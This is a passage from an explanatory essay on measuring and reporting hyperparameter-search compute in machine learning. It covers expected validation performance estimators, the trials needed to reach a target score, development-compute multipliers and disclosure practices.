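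Years of earlier tuning have already narrowed the search for good AdamW settings. Its sweep on the smallest model started with a learning rate of 0.008, 13 times the GPT-3 value, and ended with the same rate. Anyone who starts there benefits from other people's trials, which the tuning budget doesn't count. A new optimizer has only its developers' suggestions as a starting point, so giving both methods the same number of new trials can favour AdamW.

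Sweeping one hyperparameter at a time, even at length, also doesn't guarantee the best settings, as weight decay in the retrained ResNets suggested. In the August experiment, Prime Intellect found that the best agent ran out of single changes that helped, then began testing pairs of changes that were worse individually but better together. One late retest saved another 31 steps. The sweeps of the eleven optimizers did not test such pairs systematically, so both the well-tuned AdamW baseline and its rivals may have room to improve.

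## Ways to report the search

Contest organizers can fix the tuning budget in advance, but most published results come from whatever budget the researchers had, and readers usually can't tell how large it was. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to report a result together with the search behind it. A researcher who has tried 50 configurations can use the 50 scores to estimate how good the best score would have been after only 5 trials, or 20. A curve called expected validation performance shows the expected best score among *n* random configurations for each *n*. The scores come from validation data, the held-out examples that researchers use to compare configurations while keeping the test data for the end.

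### From one search to a curve

Suppose a researcher draws every configuration at random and independently of the others. Let *F(v)* be the probability that one such configuration scores *v* or less. The best of *n* configurations scores *v* or less only if all *n* of them do, so

P(best of n ≤ v) = F(v)^n

Nobody knows *F*, but *B* completed trials give an estimate of it, namely the share of trials that scored *v* or less. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, s₁ to s_B. The estimated probability that the best of *n* is no higher than s_j is (j/B)^n. Subtracting the same expression for the next score down gives the probability that the best is exactly s_j, and the expected best score is

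sum over j of s_j × [(j/B)^n − ((j − 1)/B)^n]

Statisticians call this a plug-in estimator because it plugs the observed shares in for the unknown *F*.

If four trials scored 70, 72, 75 and 80, the weights for *n* = 2 are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the estimate is 76.3. A more direct method is to average the better score from each of the six possible pairs of different trials, which gives 77.0.

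The two answers differ because the plug-in estimator draws from the list of trials with replacement. A quarter of the time it draws the same trial twice, so the "best of two" is a single random trial, which averages 74.25. The rest of the time it draws two different trials, and the better one averages 77.0. The overall average is therefore 76.3. A real search over continuous settings almost never tries the same configuration twice.

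In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that the plug-in estimate is too low on average for every *n* above 1, unless all configurations score the same. They proposed averaging the best score over all sets of *n* different trials, which removes the bias. This doesn't require listing the sets, because the trial ranked *j* from the bottom is the best one in (j − 1 choose n − 1) of the (B choose n) possible sets. In the example, 80 is the best score in three pairs, 75 in two and 72 in one.

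This kind of bias does the most harm when it is larger for one method than for the other. Tang and colleagues simulated searches based on real tuning results for two document classifiers, an LSTM and a simpler network. The LSTM was harder to tune but scored higher after enough trials. With 25 trials of each, the average plug-in curve put the simpler network ahead from trial 20 to trial 25, although the LSTM was actually better in that range.

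In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) accepted the proof but defended the plug-in estimator. They added a third estimator, which also allows repeats but ignores the order of the draws. The table applies all three to the four scores above.

| Estimator | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 74.3 | 76.3 | 78.2 |
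| Unbiased | 74.3 | 77.0 | 80.0 |
| Third estimator | 74.3 | 75.9 | 77.4 |

In simulations with 30 trials, the unbiased estimator varied most from one search to the next, and the third varied least but had the largest bias. The plug-in estimator had the lowest average squared error. The researchers then ran 100 real trials for each of two text classifiers, drew subsets of 15 to 30 trials, and counted how often each estimator ranked the worse classifier first. The unbiased estimator made this error more often than the other two. Dodge and colleagues recommend the plug-in estimator.

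However, in this last test *n* was equal to the number of trials in the subset, so the unbiased estimate was just the best score found, as the 80.0 in the table shows. The test is therefore good evidence against the usual practice of comparing two methods by their best runs, but weaker evidence against the unbiased estimator at smaller *n*.

### How many trials a reliable curve takes

The choice of estimator matters less than which trials happen to be drawn. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, reused the tuning results for the two document classifiers and drew 25 trials of each. The LSTM overtook the simpler network after 20 trials by the plug-in estimate and after 13 by the unbiased estimate. In a second draw of 25 trials, the LSTM never overtook it by either estimate.

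Researchers often measure this kind of uncertainty with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the observed scores and records how much the answer varies. It works badly here because no resample can contain a score above the best observed score. When Tang and colleagues simulated searches of 50 trials, bootstrap intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time by *n* = 20.

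Lourie, Cho and He put limits on *F* instead. If *B* trials are ranked by score, the share of all configurations that would score below the trial at any given rank follows a known probability distribution, whatever the shape of *F*, as long as scores are continuous. They use these distributions to calculate upper and lower limits for the whole of *F*, then raise both to the power *n* and convert them into a band around the curve. In simulations based on 1,024 real training runs for each of two language models, the bands contained the true curve as often as intended.

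They also recommend plotting the median best score, which half of all searches would beat. The mean can depend on very high scores that are too rare to appear in any sample, so nobody can put an upper limit on it without knowing the maximum possible score.

The bands show that a typical search reveals little. For one of the language models, covering the first *n* trials with 80% confidence took about 6.25 × *n* training runs. At that rate, a search of 48 runs covers about the first eight trials, and a curve out to 20 trials takes about 125 runs. The original proposal was appealing because researchers only had to report runs they had already done, but a curve that can settle a close comparison will often require additional runs.

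### Reconstructing a budget nobody reported

A reader can also use the curve in reverse, to find how many trials it takes for the expected best score to reach a published one. Dodge and colleagues did this in 2019 for BiDAF, a model that answers questions about a passage of text. Its developers had not reported how they chose its hyperparameters. Dodge and colleagues ran a random search over the hyperparameters that the BiDAF paper mentions and a few standard ones. The expected best score matched the published one after 55 trials, or about 18 days on one GPU. Counting only the final run would have given about eight hours.

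The 18 days are an estimate of what a random search would need, which may be far from what the developers used. Dodge and colleagues suspect that the developers tuned by hand, relying on experience. The estimate is more useful to someone who lacks that experience and wants to get the same result on new data.

The same method can reveal unequal tuning. Earlier researchers had compared a new model with three others on SciTail, a set of science questions. Reaching the published scores took 2 random trials for the simplest baseline and 20 for the new model. When Dodge and colleagues gave all four models a larger budget, they all scored well above their published results, and which model came first depended on the budget.

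According to Dodge and colleagues, a result stands if the method with the smaller tuning budget wins, since more tuning would only help it. If the method with the larger budget wins, the cause could be the method or the extra tuning. Their example is the LSTM that Melis and colleagues tuned for about 1,500 trials. A new model that beats it after 50 trials is better, but one that loses may only need more tuning.

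Budgets counted in trials can still mislead, because trials can differ in length. On a sentiment task, logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, had the higher expected score for up to about 10 trials, and a small neural network led after that. But one trial of logistic regression took 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor, while one trial of the network took 39 seconds on a GPU. About 25 trials of logistic regression fit in the time of one trial of the network, so a comparison by time would favour logistic regression for much longer.

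When Dodge and colleagues plotted time instead, three versions of another classifier each performed best at some time budget. The version with simple word vectors was best below two hours. The one that took fixed features from a pretrained language model was best between about six hours and a day, and the one that also adjusted the language model was best at ten days. An earlier paper had recommended fixed features without qualification.

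### Trials needed to reach a target

Expected validation performance gives the expected score for a chosen budget, but a fixed-score estimate needs the budget for a chosen score. The point where the curve crosses the target gives that budget only roughly. In the example with four scores, one trial in four reaches 80, so a search takes four trials on average to reach it. The plug-in curve never reaches 80, though, because for any *n* there is some chance of drawing only the worse trials.

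A simpler way to report the search is to count the configurations that reach the target. If a share *p* of configurations do, a random search needs 1/*p* trials on average to find one, and the chance that at least one of *n* trials succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Share *p* that reaches the target | Trials for an even chance | Average number of trials | Trials for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
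| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 20 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 100 | 299 |

If each trial uses *C* units of compute, reaching the target from scratch takes *C*/*p* on average. The successful trial is the final run and the failures before it are the search, so the development multiplier *k* is 1/*p*.

Suppose an old method takes 100 units of compute per run, and half of all configurations reach the target. A new method takes 10 units per run, but only one configuration in 20 reaches it. An estimate that counts only the final run shows a tenfold gain. When failed runs are included, both methods take 200 units on average, so there is no gain. For a 95% chance of success, the new method needs 590 units and the old one needs 500.

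The gain returns as people reuse the settings. After ten trainings, counting the first search, the old method has used 1,100 units and the new one 290, a ratio of 3.8. The ratio approaches ten only after many more trainings.

Real methods may show the opposite pattern, because *p* depends on how close the target is to the best score the method can reach. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, worked out how. Near the best settings, the error rises in every direction like the sides of a bowl. If γ is the number of directions that matter, the share of configurations within a distance δ of the best possible score is roughly proportional to

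δ^(γ/2)

With γ = 4, halving the distance means four times as many trials. With γ = 1, it means only 1.4 times as many.

They added a term to the law for random variation between runs, then checked it on a small language model, a text classifier and an image classifier, training each with 1,024 random configurations. The law fitted the best 34% to 57% of the scores. They could also use it to extend the curve beyond the trials they had. With 48 trials, bands based on the law remained informative past the 48th, while the earlier bands stopped being informative after the eighth. The bands based on the law require a stronger assumption, and researchers choose by eye where the law begins to apply.

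This matters for the AlexNet series because few random configurations of AlexNet would probably match its final accuracy, while the later models pass it easily. If *p* were 0.05 for AlexNet and 0.5 for EfficientNet, the 44-fold gain would become 440-fold from scratch. Nobody has measured either share, and *p* covers only the hyperparameters in the random search, so the estimate would still omit EfficientNet's architecture search.

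Estimates of *p* are also imprecise. One success in 20 trials gives a best guess of 0.05, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.001 to 0.25, or from almost 800 trials per success down to 4. Five successes in 100 trials narrow the range to 9–61 trials per success.

Luck in training also affects *p*, which is less than 1 even for good settings if some runs miss the target by chance. The published LARS recipe reaches its target in 70% of runs, so someone who uses it needs 1.4 runs on average.

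### What the calculation assumes

The first assumption is that the search is random. An expert who looks at each result before choosing the next configuration, or a good automatic tuner, will usually need fewer than 1/*p* trials. But these trials are not independent, so the formula *F*^*n* doesn't apply. Another expert would also make different choices. Lourie, Cho and He see random search as a standard way to measure how hard a method is to tune, and suggest using something better to find the settings for a product. They also warn that random search breaks down when too many hyperparameters matter at once.

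The formula *C*/*p* also assumes that failures run to the end. In the Moshi project most of them stopped early. If a failed trial uses a fraction *f* of a full run, reaching the target from scratch takes

C × [1 + f × (1/p − 1)]

With *f* = 0.1, the old method in the example needs 110 units and the new one 29, so the new method is 3.8 times more efficient even on first use. Early stopping can discard the best configuration, though, because the ranking of configurations can change late in training. Researchers also have to fix the stopping rule before the search begins for the statistics to be valid.

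The hardest assumption to defend is that both methods had a fair search space. In their sentiment experiment, Dodge and colleagues drew the network's learning rate from a range of five powers of ten, 0.000001 to 0.1. If good rates filled a quarter of one power of ten, and nothing else mattered, *p* would be 0.05. A researcher who already knew the right power of ten could search only there, which would raise *p* to 0.25 and cut the expected number of trials from 20 to 4 with no change in the method.

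Popular methods such as AdamW benefit from what researchers have already learned about which hyperparameter ranges to search. Dodge and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure how much past experience has gone into the ranges, and conclude that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair. This experience also complicates estimates of trends over time. Searching a 2012 method over ranges that researchers learned about later shows how hard the method is to tune today, which may greatly understate how hard it was to tune in 2012.

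### Measured shares for language models

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of random configurations within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss rose from 7.9% for a language model with 4 million parameters to 28.1% for one with 134 million. A random search would therefore need about 13 trials on average to find one such configuration for the small model, and between 3 and 4 for the larger one. The effective number of hyperparameters, γ, also fell towards one as the models grew.

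If this continued at larger sizes, *k* would tend to fall as final runs grew, at least for developers who tune at full size. But the tolerance of 0.1 bits per character is loose. At about four characters per token, it equals almost 0.3 in the per-token loss that Wen and colleagues used to compare optimizers, or about seven times the gap between MuonH and AdamW. With a tolerance ten times tighter and γ = 1, the larger model's share would fall from 28% to about 9% under the law above, and the search would take 11 trials. The shares are also relative to each model's own best loss, whereas a fixed-score estimate would need the share that reaches one common target.

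These results bear on efficiency estimates that rely on small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues tried to fit scaling laws to the best of 4, 16, 64 or 256 configurations at each model size. They saw no law with 4 configurations, and 16 were too few for a reliable one. With 64 they could see a law but not extrapolate it well, and only 256 gave an accurate fit. How they counted parameters made little difference by comparison. Gundlach and colleagues trained models about as small, which adds to the doubt about the LSTM's inherited settings.

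The 2026 paper also gives an example of a careful comparison between an old design and a new one. The original Transformer normalized its signals after each block of computation (post-norm), while later versions do it before (pre-norm). Lourie and colleagues trained both designs at three sizes. At the two smaller sizes, they tried about 512 configurations of the older design and 128 of the newer one. At the largest size, they tried 128 of each. By their figures, all of this took less compute than five runs of a model with a billion parameters.

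Pre-norm was more efficient than post-norm across the sizes tested. It was also easier to tune, and many post-norm configurations remained stuck at a worse score even at the largest size. These advantages are separate, and an estimate based on final runs would include only the efficiency gain.

When Lourie and colleagues extrapolated beyond the tested sizes, the result depended on what they assumed about the lowest possible loss. If each design had its own limit, the fitted curves showed post-norm eventually overtaking pre-norm, but if both had the same limit, pre-norm stayed ahead. They found that estimates of this limit vary widely from one sample of runs to another, so they put more trust in comparisons near the sizes they had trained.

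### Why the method does not fit the largest models

Developers train a frontier model once, or restart it a few times, so they don't have enough scores to estimate *F*. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's final run cost about $390 million. At that price, training 48 random configurations would have cost almost $19 billion, nearly four times what OpenAI is thought to have spent on all its R&D compute that year.

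Extensive search becomes impossible at scale (Lourie, He and Cho, 2025), so developers tune small models and carry the settings over. The search then consists of many trials that each use a tiny part of the final run's compute, so *k* is far below 1/*p*. The success of the final run depends on how well the settings carry over. A tuning curve for the small models shows how thoroughly the developers searched at that size, but it can't show how likely the large run was to fail.

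For these models, the total compute of the search is more useful to report than a curve. Dodge and colleagues repeated the search for BiDAF, but outsiders cannot reconstruct the total that way for these models, so the developer has to disclose it.

### What researchers disclose

An early proposal came from Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019) in *Green AI*, which argued that researchers should treat efficiency as a goal alongside accuracy. They describe the cost of a result as proportional to a product:

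cost per example × size of the dataset × number of experiments

The first two factors also appear in Hernandez and Brown's formula for the AlexNet series. The third accounts for the search, which their formula leaves out. Because the factors are multiplied, a hundred trials of a small model can use as much compute as one run of a model a hundred times larger.

The number of experiments is an accurate measure of compute only if all the experiments are about the same size. For LISA, multiplying the number of jobs by the compute of a full training gives about 575,000 GPU-hours, 2.4 times the logged total. The error is far larger for SmolLM3. Its ablations would have used more than 100 times the main run's compute if each had been full-sized, but they used 42% of it.

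Conferences have tried checklists. NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2018 and made it compulsory for submissions the next year. The checklist now includes a question about whether the project used more compute than the experiments in the paper, which is the right question for development compute. But an author can answer yes without giving an amount, and that answer would be true of almost every project.

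Dodge and colleagues proposed a more detailed list of what to report: the hardware, the average running time, the range searched for each hyperparameter, the number of trials, the method for choosing configurations, and the expected validation performance. They checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a language processing conference, to see how much of this researchers already reported.

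| Item | Share of papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| Best hyperparameters, at least in part | 74% |
| Code | 30% |
| Hardware | 18% |
| Running time | 14% |
| Number of trials | 10% |
| Distribution of scores | 10% |
| Ranges searched | 8% |

The papers usually reported the final settings but rarely described the search that led to them. Calculating search compute requires at least the number of trials and the time each one took, so a reader could have done it for at most five of the 50 papers. These papers came out before the checklist, so the figures cover only voluntary reporting and do not show whether a compulsory form would produce complete or honest answers.

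Morrison and colleagues ask for less, hoping that more developers will provide it. They would like a breakdown by training stage, but say that reporting only that development took *N* times the compute of the final training would be a significant improvement. In the notation used here, *N* is *k* − 1, so for Olmo 3 *N* is 4.6 and *k* is 5.6. Morrison and colleagues point out that their own accounts cover a complicated project with several models, which weakens the claim that such reporting is impractical.

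A ratio also suits companies that keep their compute budgets private, since it doesn't reveal how much compute they used. But the confusion over the earlier OLMo models shows that the ratio needs a definition. A developer would have to state the unit, which runs count as final, whether synthetic data is included, and which models share the search.

### What a fixed-score dataset would need

A dataset like the AlexNet series would need several more entries for each model to include the search, and no single proposal covers them all.

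| Entry | Where it could come from |
|---|---|
| Compute of every trial, including those stopped early | Project logs; the 2019 checklist gives only the number of trials and their average time |
| Whether and when each trial reached the target | Learning curves for all trials; a curve of expected best scores gives only final scores |
| Hyperparameter ranges and search method | The 2019 checklist |
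| Development compute outside the reported search | Morrison and colleagues' multiplier; the NeurIPS question shows only whether there was any |
| Other models that used the same search | None of these proposals |
| What was already public when the search began | None of these proposals |

A multiplier for each record-setting model would be enough to correct a halving time if developers defined it the same way every year. But the multiplier would not show how much of the compute went towards reaching the chosen score, such as AlexNet's accuracy. A developer who tunes a model for high accuracy does much more searching than AlexNet's accuracy requires, and the multiplier includes all of it. Separating out the compute used to reach the chosen score requires the scores of individual trials.

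Lourie and colleagues published this kind of data for the three models in their 2025 paper, with the configurations and full learning curves of all 1,024 runs per model. Anyone can choose a target and calculate *p* from these data. But each model's data cover one method on a different task, so they cannot show a trend.

Filling the gap for old image classifiers would now be cheap. Training each of the six models in the AlexNet series once to AlexNet's accuracy takes 3.8 × 10^17 FLOP in total. Running 125 random configurations of each model for the same length would take about 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP. On H100-class chips running at only 5% of peak speed, that is about 270 GPU-hours, or roughly $540 at $2 an hour. This would measure *p* for each model under today's search ranges, but the compute used to invent the models would remain unknown.
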